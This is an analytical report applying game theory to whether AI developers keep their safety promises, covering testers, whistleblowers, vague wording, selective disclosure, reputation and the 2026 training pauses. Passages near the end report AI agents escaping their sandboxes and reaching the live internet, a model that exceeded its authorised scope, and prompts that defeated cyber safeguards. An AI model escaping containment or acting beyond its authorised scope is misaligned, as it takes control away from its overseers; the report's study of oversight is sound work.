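Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The British institute is not a regulator. In 2024 it said that it would publish only some of its results, withholding proprietary, sensitive and security-related information, and that it did not aim to declare any system safe. American officials face a stricter limit, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure information that a public body received in confidence.

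The two bodies published joint reports in late 2024 on pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. In September 2025 the American centre published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The centre did not need permission to test those models because anyone can download their weights.

Selective publication makes cooperation harder to sustain. If a tester sees an alarm with probability 0.10 when the developer keeps its promise and 0.30 when it doesn't, but publishes only one alarm in five at random, the public sees an alarm with probability 0.02 or 0.06. A published alarm is as informative as before (ℓ = 3), but the developer now needs a δ of at least 0.93 instead of 0.71, because punishment is rarer. If officials hold back the findings that would embarrass a developer most, the published ones are also less informative. In either case the public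 learns almost nothing from silence, since officials may have found no problem, raised one privately, or never tested the model.

Developers do not pay government testers' salaries, so the testers have one less motive to soften a report. But they still rely on developers to grant access voluntarily, and their ministers may want the country's AI companies to do well. The law also gives them little incentive to publish, because it punishes them for revealing too much but rarely for revealing too little.

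A government, however, can use a signal without publishing it. Unlike a customer, who achieves little by leaving alone, it can cancel contracts or threaten legislation without waiting for others. It avoids A's problem of not knowing what B saw, though it still has to punish a developer that it believes was unlucky. Officials could also easily waive a private punishment, since nobody outside would notice if they stopped carrying it out.

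### Employees

Staff often see a breach as it happens. An engineer who knows that a monitor has been off for a month has evidence that no customer could obtain, and ℓ is close to unlimited for that engineer. The obstacle is that employees can suffer for speaking up.

Employees who own shares in the company lose money if disclosing a breach lowers the share price, even if nobody identifies them as the source. Someone with shares worth $2 million who expects a disclosure to cut the price by a tenth would expect to lose $200,000. The loss is most immediate before a stock-market listing, which Anthropic is preparing for. Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding equity addresses the same conflict of interest, but it cannot apply to staff the company pays partly in shares.

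California's SB 53 makes reporting less risky for some employees. It forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report certain dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, and it bars contracts that would prevent such reports. The act does not list newspapers among these recipients. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

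SB 53 may not protect an employee who reports a broken voluntary promise. If OpenAI skips a step that only its Preparedness Framework requires, it may not have violated the law, so a report may be protected only if the omission also creates a danger of the kind the law covers.

Non-disclosure terms can silence people who have already left. In May 2024, after its exit agreements had become public, OpenAI released former staff from terms under which they could have lost vested shares for criticising the company. A resignation without an explanation is weak evidence of a breach because people leave jobs for many reasons. If a safety researcher resigns in 2 per cent of months at a careful developer and 3 per cent at a careless one, ℓ is only 1.5. A researcher who gives up valuable shares to describe a specific breach is far more convincing, since few people would give up that much to repeat a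 rumour.

Embedded evaluators give staff a less risky way to speak up. Anthropic's employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026). NDTV reports that METR also wants developers to allow private interviews with staff. If an evaluator speaks to forty people in private, the company cannot easily tell which of them described the problem.

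Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A refusal can therefore become a public signal, though a weak one if OpenAI often refuses for innocent reasons. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

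Silence from staff is informative only if many of them would know about a breach. Suppose each employee who knows of a breach has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it to outsiders. A breach known to ten people then has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret, and one known to 200 has a 13 per cent chance. The second figure may be higher in practice, because each person may be waiting for someone else to report first. No employee openly reported any of the eleven late or missing disclosures in the earlier table, although one may have prompted a journalist's question.

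Employees who each hold part of the evidence are in the same position as testers A and B. One may have seen a warning and put it down to chance, without knowing that a colleague on another team had seen a second. An escrow could help by keeping each employee's report sealed until another report described the same problem, then passing both to a regulator or an evaluator, so that nobody would have to speak first and alone. It would need an exception for immediate dangers, because a second witness might never come forward.

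## Choosing promises whose breach is hard to detect

An employee can report a breach only if the promise was specific enough to break. A developer writes its own promises, so its wording partly determines how easily anyone could catch it breaking them. This report has so far treated the probabilities p and q as outside the developer's control, like the demand for a cartel's product, but they depend partly on that wording.

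### Credit for a promise nobody can check

Suppose a developer can word the same promise firmly or vaguely. The firm version has the alarm probabilities used earlier, 0.10 and 0.30, so the developer's best average payoff is 8. Outsiders cannot check the vague version, so ℓ is 1.

No threat can enforce the vague promise, because cooperation in the running example requires an ℓ above 1.4. The developer will keep it only if it would have behaved that way without it. But if customers trust the vague promise as much as the firm one, the developer earns 14 a month by breaking it and 10 by keeping it, compared with 8 under the firm wording. Developers would then always prefer promises that nobody can check. Even honest developers would, because a vague promise spares them the losses from false alarms, so vague wording alone doesn't prove bad faith.

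The argument fails if customers understand the signal. They would see that the developer loses nothing by breaking the vague promise, expect it to do so, and give the promise no credit. The developer would then earn 0 with the vague wording and 8 with the firm wording, so it would choose the firm wording. Some customers might still trust a developer because they think it would be careful anyway, but the promise would add nothing to that trust.

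Real audiences probably include both kinds of customer. If a share c believes vague promises and the rest ignore them, a developer that breaks its vague promise earns 14c, which is more than 8 if c is above 57 per cent. A developer that would keep its promise regardless earns 10c, so it gains from vagueness only if c is above 80 per cent. Between 57 and 80 per cent, only a developer that plans a breach gains from vague wording, so an attentive customer could treat such wording as a warning. Above 80 per cent, both kinds of developer gain from it, so customers can infer little from it. Nobody has measured c for any AI company.

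### Effort follows what outsiders can see

Customers who ignore every promise they can't check cause a different problem, because developers may then neglect those promises. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) describes a similar problem with an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays for measured results, and time spent on one task leaves less for another, the employee neglects the unmeasured work. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may stop encouraging curiosity. An employer may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage, even when it could measure and reward part of the job.

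Suppose a developer has ten safety staff, five who run published tests and five who protect the model weights, and each team's contribution to safety is the square root of its size, for a total of about 4.5. If customers reward only published tests and the developer moves three people from security to testing, the total falls to 4.2, although the visible work has improved. If the developer also hires four more testers because of the reward, the total rises to 4.9. Rewarding visible work can therefore improve safety when it leads the developer to hire more staff, but can reduce safety when it only moves existing staff out of less visible work.

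Anthropic had a similar problem with its own rules. Its original policy required it to assess its models every three months, a promise outsiders could check by the calendar. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive work.

### Tests that nobody reports

Developers also choose which test results to publish. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why, in theory, this shouldn't help them hide anything.

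Suppose everyone knows that every developer tests its model. Safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a developer can stay silent but can't publish a false score. If customers assume a silent developer scores 50, the average, every developer above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so customers lower their estimate, and developers above 25 publish too. This unravelling continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish, and customers assume any silent developer has that score.

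Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that the process stops early if outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Suppose 30 per cent of tests go badly and developers hide only the bad results. If developers test 50 models out of 100, they publish nothing about the 50 untested models and the 15 with bad results, so 23 per cent of the models without published results did badly in testing. If they test 90, they publish nothing about 10 untested models and 27 with bad results, and the share rises to 73 per cent.

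An untested model may be just as dangerous as a tested one, so the table also gives the chance that a model is bad when its developer says nothing. In the last column, scores again run from 0 to 100, and a developer is assumed to hide any score lower than customers would expect if it said nothing.

| Share of models that developers test | Chance that silence hides a bad result | Chance that the model is bad, given silence | Scores that developers hide |
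|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 23 per cent | 46 per cent | Below 41 |
| 90 per cent | 73 per cent | 81 per cent | Below 24 |
| 99 per cent | 97 per cent | 98 per cent | Below 9 |

A developer with something to hide is least likely to be caught when many models go untested. A promise to publish "findings" at each release helps outsiders little, because they don't know which tests to expect. If the developer instead promises to run and report a named test, a missing report means that it either skipped the test or is withholding a result it dislikes.

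Regularly publishing a test's results can have the same effect as naming the test. OpenAI has reported results from Cyber Range, its simulated hacking exercises, since April 2025, so readers would notice if a new system card left them out. But developers often replace tests for good reasons, such as the tests becoming too easy for newer models, so a developer can give an innocent explanation for dropping one. It is even harder for outsiders to detect the omission of a new internal test that no earlier card has mentioned.

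Developers do publish some bad results. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported that testers had found six prompts that reliably defeated one of the model's main cybersecurity safeguards, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had found another in about ten hours. But the institute already knew its own result, so OpenAI could not have hidden it by letting people assume the test never took place. Google's case is harder to interpret. In February 2026 it told the Midas Project that further tests had confirmed Deep Think was safe, but did not share the results. By Grossman's and Milgrom's reasoning, outsiders who know that a test exists should be suspicious if its scores are missing, but Google may only have been waiting for the model card it published a few days later.

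Developers could remove much of the doubt about whether they report every safety result by announcing each test before running it, as medical researchers register clinical trials. Outsiders could then see when a result was missing, although a developer could still choose easy tests.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced this pledge with a public roadmap of safety goals and with regular Risk Reports. Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some circumstances, including when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The table compares the old pledge with the main new promises.

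| Promise | Who decides whether it applies | How outsiders could learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Before version 3.0: don't train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Anthropic, by judging what its models can do | Anthropic announces that a model has crossed a threshold, then carries on without the safeguards |
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Nobody, since the due date is fixed | Six months pass without a report |
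| Grade its own progress on the roadmap | Anthropic, which sets the goals and may change them | Anthropic stops publishing grades |
| Get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted" | Anthropic's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Staff who have read the full report object |
| Delay a highly capable model while Anthropic has a significant lead | Anthropic, which needs "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model | Probably never |

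The promises that outsiders can easily check are less demanding than the old pledge. Anthropic could publish a Risk Report about a dangerous model on time and keep using the model. But the reports create some new obligations. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to maintain it or to disclose noteworthy changes, usually in a later report. An embedded evaluator who found that a safeguard had lapsed without disclosure would have good evidence of a breach.

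Anthropic's old pledge was demanding but hard to check. It applied only if Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed a threshold. If Anthropic concluded that a model had not, outsiders would have seen the same announcement whether or not the conclusion was correct. This created a temptation to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, and Holden Karnofsky called the pressure to do so "enormous."

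Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate", which made a law holding its competitors to similar rules less likely.

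Anthropic's other reason is that the science is uncertain. It writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which precautions would then be enough. The policy's history partly supports this. In 2024 the company downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently, because it decided that the level of ability it had first considered did not require stronger precautions. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which it thought could miss new dangers or raise unnecessary alarms. A sceptic could see the same changes as retreats from inconvenient rules, and the published reasons can't settle which reading is right.

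Some people thought the old pledge was more binding than its wording justified. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In a comment on the piece, one reader recalled Anthropic employees telling him, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. These accounts come from people who follow AI safety closely. If they mistook a revisable policy for a binding one, ordinary customers who had heard of it may well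 have done the same.

If Anthropic had only wanted to be trusted without having to act on its pledge, it could have kept the pledge and continued to find that its models fell short of the thresholds. Instead, it withdrew the pledge publicly and accepted the criticism, which counts against the simplest version of the argument about vague promises. But a company that expected to break its pledge openly would also prefer to withdraw it first. Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued, had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic was being honest or calculating.

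Critics object mainly to what replaced the pledge. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks readers have to rely on trust, since Anthropic can change the contents at any time. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, though it praises the company's transparency. GovAI favors the change on balance, because it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It adds that the effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react.

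The thinner framework that Anthropic wrote to satisfy SB 53 fits the theory more closely. According to Gallagher, it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding precautions to them, and the more detailed promises remain in the voluntary policy. Even an honest developer has a reason to divide its promises this way. If a false alarm can bring a fine as well as a loss of trust, firm wording becomes riskier, and the developer will want to be vague in any document a court might read.

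The criticism reached a wider public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it is not a safe AI company. The signatories include Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Holmström, and both people who want AI development to slow down and people who want it to speed up. Mint reports that they questioned the removal of the commitment to pause.

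Their accusation closely resembles the argument that developers collect trust for promises they need not keep. The word "quietly" poorly describes the February change, which Anthropic announced and Kaplan defended in an interview, but it fits the thinner legal framework better. The statement is also not wholly independent of the earlier criticism, since the heads of the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project both signed it. Some other signatories run AI companies and may gain if customers doubt Anthropic.

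The share offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint. This doesn't show that investors disregard safety promises, because they had known about the February change for almost nine months and could already have taken it into account. They may also care more about revenue than about any pledge. But if the change reduced trust in Anthropic, it did not stop the company from selling shares at that price.

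Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered a similar list of complaints from Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Amodei cited decisions that had lost the company money or political support, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively. Such decisions are better evidence of sincerity than promises, but outsiders still can't tell from them whether Anthropic would pause if pausing meant falling behind.

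### OpenAI's condition on autonomy

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI explained an existing promise in a way that made it less demanding, without changing the promise itself. It wrote in the system card, published with the model on 5 February 2026, that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project reads the promise as requiring the safeguards against misbehaviour for any model with a High cybersecurity rating, while OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

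A reviewer had already noticed the ambiguity in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists these safeguards among the requirements for High cyber ability but adds the word "probably". That supports OpenAI's claim that the clause was unclear, although the reviewer leaned towards the stricter reading. The version published by AI Lab Watch under the same title makes the broader objection that OpenAI generally didn't say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion.

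OpenAI had been monitoring the model's internal use for five months. But the monitoring happened after the fact, and the company conceded that it could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal risks. Whether OpenAI broke its promise therefore depends almost entirely on which reading is correct and whether the model had long-range autonomy.

The card contains evidence both for and against the model's autonomy. OpenAI observed that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the problems in a test by the security company Irregular that required it to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according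 to an OpenAI spokesperson, indirect tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about cybersecurity and long-range autonomy in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but rated it High because it couldn't rule that out. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, yet concluded that the model lacked that ability. Applying the cautious rule to both would probably have required the extra safeguards. OpenAI could answer that the evidence was stronger for cybersecurity, since the model had passed all three of OpenAI's cyber thresholds.

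The strongest complaint is that OpenAI could easily have clarified the clause before the release, as the Midas Project argued, because California's law lets a company change its own framework. Tyler Johnston, the project's founder, told Nolan that the apparent violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law asks for so little. If a company clarifies a rule only when it is about to apply, outsiders cannot know what the rule originally meant. By July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

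### Strategic vagueness or honest uncertainty

A single vague clause doesn't show whether a developer wants room to cheat or doesn't know what to promise. Both kinds of developer would write one, and both would call it ambiguous if accused of a breach. A pattern of decisions is more informative.

One pattern to look for is whether a company consistently resolves doubts about its promises in its own favour. Suppose an honestly uncertain developer chooses the less demanding reading of an unclear clause half the time, and a strategic one always does. An observer who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer is strategic should raise that to 33 per cent after one such reading and 67 per cent after three in a row. OpenAI chose the less demanding reading on autonomy, and again when it published no risk tiers, but it chose the more demanding one when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High. Anyone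 counting such cases also has to correct for selective reporting, because watchdogs publicise loose interpretations, while strict ones seldom make the news.

What a clause is vague about also matters. Uncertain science can explain why a developer leaves a threshold for autonomy undefined, but not why it is vague about matters it controls, such as which tests it will run, when it will publish them and who will decide. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does fairly well by this standard because it sets a fixed schedule for Risk Reports and a 30-day target for outside reviewers' comments. OpenAI's commitment to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" does worse, because the company could have listed the cases in which it would not use them.

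Internal drafts would be better evidence than either pattern. If staff had proposed a clear, workable definition and executives had rejected it because it might delay a release, few people would still believe the developer was honestly uncertain. Outsiders are unlikely to see such drafts unless a court or an employee makes them public.

A developer could also let an outsider interpret unclear clauses before anyone knows how a new model will perform. A developer that wrote vague clauses because it was honestly uncertain would lose little by this, apart from the risk that the outsider makes mistakes. One that was vague for strategic reasons would have much more reason to refuse, because it would lose the freedom to interpret the clauses in its own favour. At present, developers mostly interpret their own clauses. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling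 Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff, makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

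## Reputation as a belief about what kind of developer it is

When a developer interprets its own clauses, outsiders have to guess how it will use that freedom, often by judging what kind of company it is. Economists call that judgment a reputation, but they use the word in two senses.

In the models so far, a developer has a good reputation while its audience is in the trusting phase of a trigger strategy. Everyone assumes that the developer would breach if that were profitable, and trusts it because the threat of punishment makes a breach unprofitable. Reputation can also mean a belief about the developer's type. A committed developer keeps its promise whether or not a breach would be profitable, while an opportunist keeps it only when that is more profitable. Customers don't know which type they face, so they estimate how likely the developer is to be committed and revise that estimate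 as signals arrive.

### Why an opportunist imitates a committed developer

The idea of types came from a puzzle about games with a known last round, in which cooperation should unravel from the end back to the beginning. In several 1982 papers, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson explained how cooperation could still occur in the early rounds. Their explanation relies on one side not knowing the other's characteristics, as Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson recount in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004).

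Suppose a developer will deal with customers for exactly twelve months, and customers see every breach. They initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer is committed, and they rely on it in any month when they think it is at least 50 per cent likely to comply. An opportunist will breach in the last month, so customers will rely on the developer then only if they are at least 50 per cent sure it is committed. A month earlier, 25 per cent is enough, because an opportunist will sometimes comply to be trusted in the last month. The requirement halves again for each month before that, to 12.5 and then 6.25 per cent. The initial 10 per cent is therefore enough while at least four months remain, counting the current one. With the running example's π = 10, g = 4 and δ = 0.9, an opportunist complies for certain in the first eight months and begins to breach occasionally in the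 ninth.

A developer that expects one model to decide the AI race is in a similar position. The threat of losing trust can still restrain it until shortly before the end of the race, if its audience thinks it might be sincere.

In 1992 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine extended the argument to noisy signals. They showed that a patient enough player earns, in every equilibrium, almost as much as if it could publicly commit to its best course of action. An opportunist could copy a committed developer every month. Whenever customers distrusted it, they would on average see fewer alarms than they expected and raise their estimate that it was committed. This can happen only a limited number of times before they trust it.

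With alarm probabilities of 0.10 and 0.30 and the same initial belief of 10 per cent, the developer would go without trust for at most about 63 months on average. At a monthly δ of 0.999, its average payoff would be at least 9.4, more than the 8 a trigger strategy can achieve. If its investors expect 15 per cent a year, however, the guaranteed average falls to 4.8. The calculation also assumes customers keep seeing the alarms after they leave.

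### How the estimate moves

Suppose customers are 90 per cent sure that a developer is committed, and expect an opportunist to breach every month. The odds of commitment are then 9 to 1. An alarm is three times as likely after a breach as after compliance, so one alarm cuts the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent, and a second cuts them to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. A quiet month has a probability of 0.9 if the developer complies and 0.7 if it breaches, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.29. It therefore takes between four and five quiet months to make up for one alarm.

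The estimate moves less if customers expect an opportunist to behave well most of the time. If they think it breaches in one month out of ten, its alarm probability is 0.12, and an alarm lowers the estimate only from 90 to 88 per cent. If they think it never breaches, an alarm doesn't change the estimate.

### How a reputation wears out

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson prove that under noisy monitoring an opportunist cannot keep a false reputation forever. If customers were sure that even an opportunist would comply this month, they would put any alarm down to bad luck and keep the same estimate of what kind of developer they are dealing with. If their trust depends only on that estimate, an opportunist would lose nothing by breaching, so it would breach, and customers would have been wrong to be sure. An opportunist must therefore breach at least some of the time. Its breaches make alarms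 slightly more frequent, so customers eventually learn that it is an opportunist.

A developer with a strong reputation loses little of it when a breach sets off an alarm. If customers are 99 per cent sure that a developer is committed, an alarm lowers their estimate only to 97 per cent, even if they expect an opportunist to breach every month. A committed developer doesn't gradually lose its reputation in this way, because its alarms stay as rare as customers expect from a committed developer.

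The proof has four conditions:

- Every signal is possible whatever the developer does, so no single signal is conclusive.
- Customers could eventually work out any constant pattern of conduct from how often each signal occurs.
- Customers have one best response to a committed developer.
- An opportunist would not behave like a committed developer if they met customers only once.

AI developers don't always meet the first two conditions. A leaked record that no compliant developer could have produced exposes a breach at once. Cripps and colleagues note that under perfect monitoring, where every breach is exposed, a reputation can last for ever because the developer never risks losing it by breaking a promise. If a promise has an undefined threshold, customers cannot learn from the signals whether the developer is keeping it, however long they watch, so a false reputation for keeping it may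 also last.

This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee, which concerns the developer's payoff as valued at the start, when the distant future counts for little. Cripps and colleagues keep the developer's patience fixed and study the long run. Once customers know that they face an opportunist, play settles into a pattern that would have been possible if they had always known. In the running example, the best remaining outcome is the trigger strategy's payoff of 8, and the worst is no trust at all. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) covers the case in which the developer cannot see what its customers believe.

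An opportunist can take a long time to lose its reputation. If it breaches every month, typical signals lower its reputation from 90 per cent to 50 per cent in about 14 months. If it breaches in one month out of ten, and customers expect this, the same fall takes about 87 years.

### What renews the doubt

Reputations wear out, so Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs something to keep renewing uncertainty about types. One way is to let the type change over time, as in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*.

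New leaders or owners could have this effect on an AI developer. Suppose customers believe that half of all new leadership teams are committed, and that the old team's record is no guide to the new one. A change of leaders then resets the company's reputation to 50 per cent. A company that was at 90 per cent loses as much as it would from two alarms, and one that was at 10 per cent gains as much as it would from almost nine quiet months. A stock-market listing like Anthropic's in November 2026 should have a weaker effect, because it brings in new shareholders but can leave the same people in charge.

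A developer can also regain its reputation once people forget its breaches. In the model of *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022), customers see only a seller's recent actions, not their order. If a patient seller gains at least as much from cheating when customers trust it as when they don't, it can do best by cheating while it is trusted and then rebuilding its reputation. The running example meets this condition, since a breach gains the developer 4 while it is trusted and nothing otherwise. A fast release cycle that makes old breaches irrelevant could encourage the same pattern.

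### When outsiders see the delay but not the danger

Some safety promises require an action only in certain circumstances. A developer that promises to hold back dangerous models wants a reputation for delaying when there is a real danger, not just for delaying often. Luo and Wolitzky (2024) study this problem in *Marginal Reputation* for a long-lived player who sees a private signal before each action. Its opponents see its past actions but never the signals.

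Their main example is deterrence. A country wants potential attackers to believe that it fights back if, and only if, it detects an attack. Suppose it fights half the time. A country that fights at random half the time has the same record, but it doesn't deter attackers, because it is just as likely to fight them if they stay peaceful. Earlier theorems about reputation guarantee the first country almost nothing, because they allow for opponents who conclude that it fights at random.

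Luo and Wolitzky found a condition under which opponents must draw the right conclusion. Suppose the country gets 1 for leaving a peaceful neighbour alone, 0 for fighting back against a detected attack, x for fighting when it has detected nothing and y for letting a detected attack pass. If x + y is less than 1, the country loses less by fighting when it has detected an attack. Even an opportunist that had to fight half the time would then choose to fight when it detected attacks, so a record of fighting at the right rate is credible evidence that the country responds to attacks. A patient country can be sure of the full benefit of its reputation, even if attackers initially think it unlikely to be committed. If x + y is more than 1, an opportunist that had to fight some of the time would rather do so when it had detected nothing. Reputation then gains the country almost nothing, however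 patient it is, if attackers initially think it unlikely to be committed.

An AI developer's choice to delay a model works the same way. An opportunist may delay some of its models to build a reputation, but it will choose the ones that cost it least to delay. The table shows this for a developer that delays half its models, when half of all models are dangerous. The costs are illustrative.

| Situation | Cost of delaying a safe model | Cost of delaying a dangerous model | Models an opportunist delays |
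|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model would bring lawsuits and repairs if released | 10 | 8 | The dangerous ones |
| The dangerous ability is also what customers pay for | 10 | 14 | The safe ones |
| As in the first row, but any delay also brings publicity worth 3 | 7 | 5 | The dangerous ones |
| As in the first row, but a delay saves 5 when computing power is short, which is half the time | 10, or 5 in a shortage | 8, or 3 in a shortage | Those that coincide with a shortage |

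A record of delays is informative in the first and third rows. The publicity makes delays more attractive, but equally so for safe and dangerous models, so it doesn't change which ones the developer holds back. It is therefore more important to ask whether the developer gave up less by delaying because the danger was real than whether the delay made good marketing. In the second row the record is misleading, and in the last row it only shows when the company was short of computers.

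Even when the costs are right, the record may be uninformative if outsiders think some developers delay at a fixed rate whatever their tests find. Luo and Wolitzky show that their result still holds if opponents consider this kind of player much less likely than one that responds to real signals. Someone who believes that AI companies hold back every other model for show will learn little from another delay.

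### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a reputation of this conditional kind. It said that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and that it had acted on this commitment by pausing after the attack on Hugging Face. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI's *pacing our model development* says that the company did not pause all research, training or customer-facing products.

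Outsiders knew one of the reasons for the pause because Hugging Face had already reported the attack. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI responds to dangers everyone can see, but weaker evidence of what it would do about a danger only its staff knew of. OpenAI also had a private reason, which was preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

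OpenAI paused training in September, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. In a statement reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, it said that agents testing its defences had found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. It fixed the flaws before restarting. This account makes the danger look real, since a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own defences. But the account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders could observe neither the pause nor its cause. Luo and Wolitzky's argument requires that outsiders can at least see the action, which here is the pause.

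Outsiders can more easily confirm that a company has not released a model. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, although he said the published information didn't show how likely it was to cause harm. Both were commenting in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Baronchelli's comparison suggests that this case belongs in the first row of the table. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI loses less by holding the model back if the fault is real, which makes its explanation believable. It also makes the decision weak evidence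 about whether OpenAI would hold back a model with a danger that its customers didn't mind.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is harder to classify. The company said the model was too dangerous to release, partly because of its advanced cybersecurity abilities, and released a version with guardrails, Fable, two months later. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathises with cynics who call such statements scaremongering for marketing. *The Day After Mythos* reports that some people suspected either marketing or an attempt to distract from a shortage of computing power, though its author is not so sure. A shortage would do more than a marketing motive to undermine the record. The cybersecurity skills that made Mythos dangerous were presumably also valuable to some customers, as in the second row, so an opportunist with enough computing power would have released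 it. The delay therefore counts in Anthropic's favour if a shortage was not the real reason.

Calls for the whole industry to slow down are less informative about what kind of developer a company is than a pause by that company alone. In September, the heads of several leading laboratories endorsed a slowdown. Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the investor Bill Gurley have argued that an agreement to slow down could freeze the leaders' advantage. If so, a leading company would gain from it whether or not the danger was real. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were also competing for market dominance before planned share listings. Each therefore has a reason to want its rival to slow down, but also a reason not to slow down alone.

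A developer could avoid most of these doubts by publishing the test results behind each delay and letting an outsider check them. Its audience would then see the signal as well as the action, and Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee would apply without any condition on costs. The developer would also need to publish results for the models it released, because a list of justified delays would not reveal the dangers it ignored.

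### Which model fits AI developers

The trigger model and the type model make different predictions about what happens after a breach.

| Event | If reputation is a trigger | If reputation is a belief about type |
|---|---|---|
| One ambiguous alarm | Customers carry out the agreed punishment, even if they are sure it was bad luck | Customers lower their estimate, but only slightly if the record is long and good |
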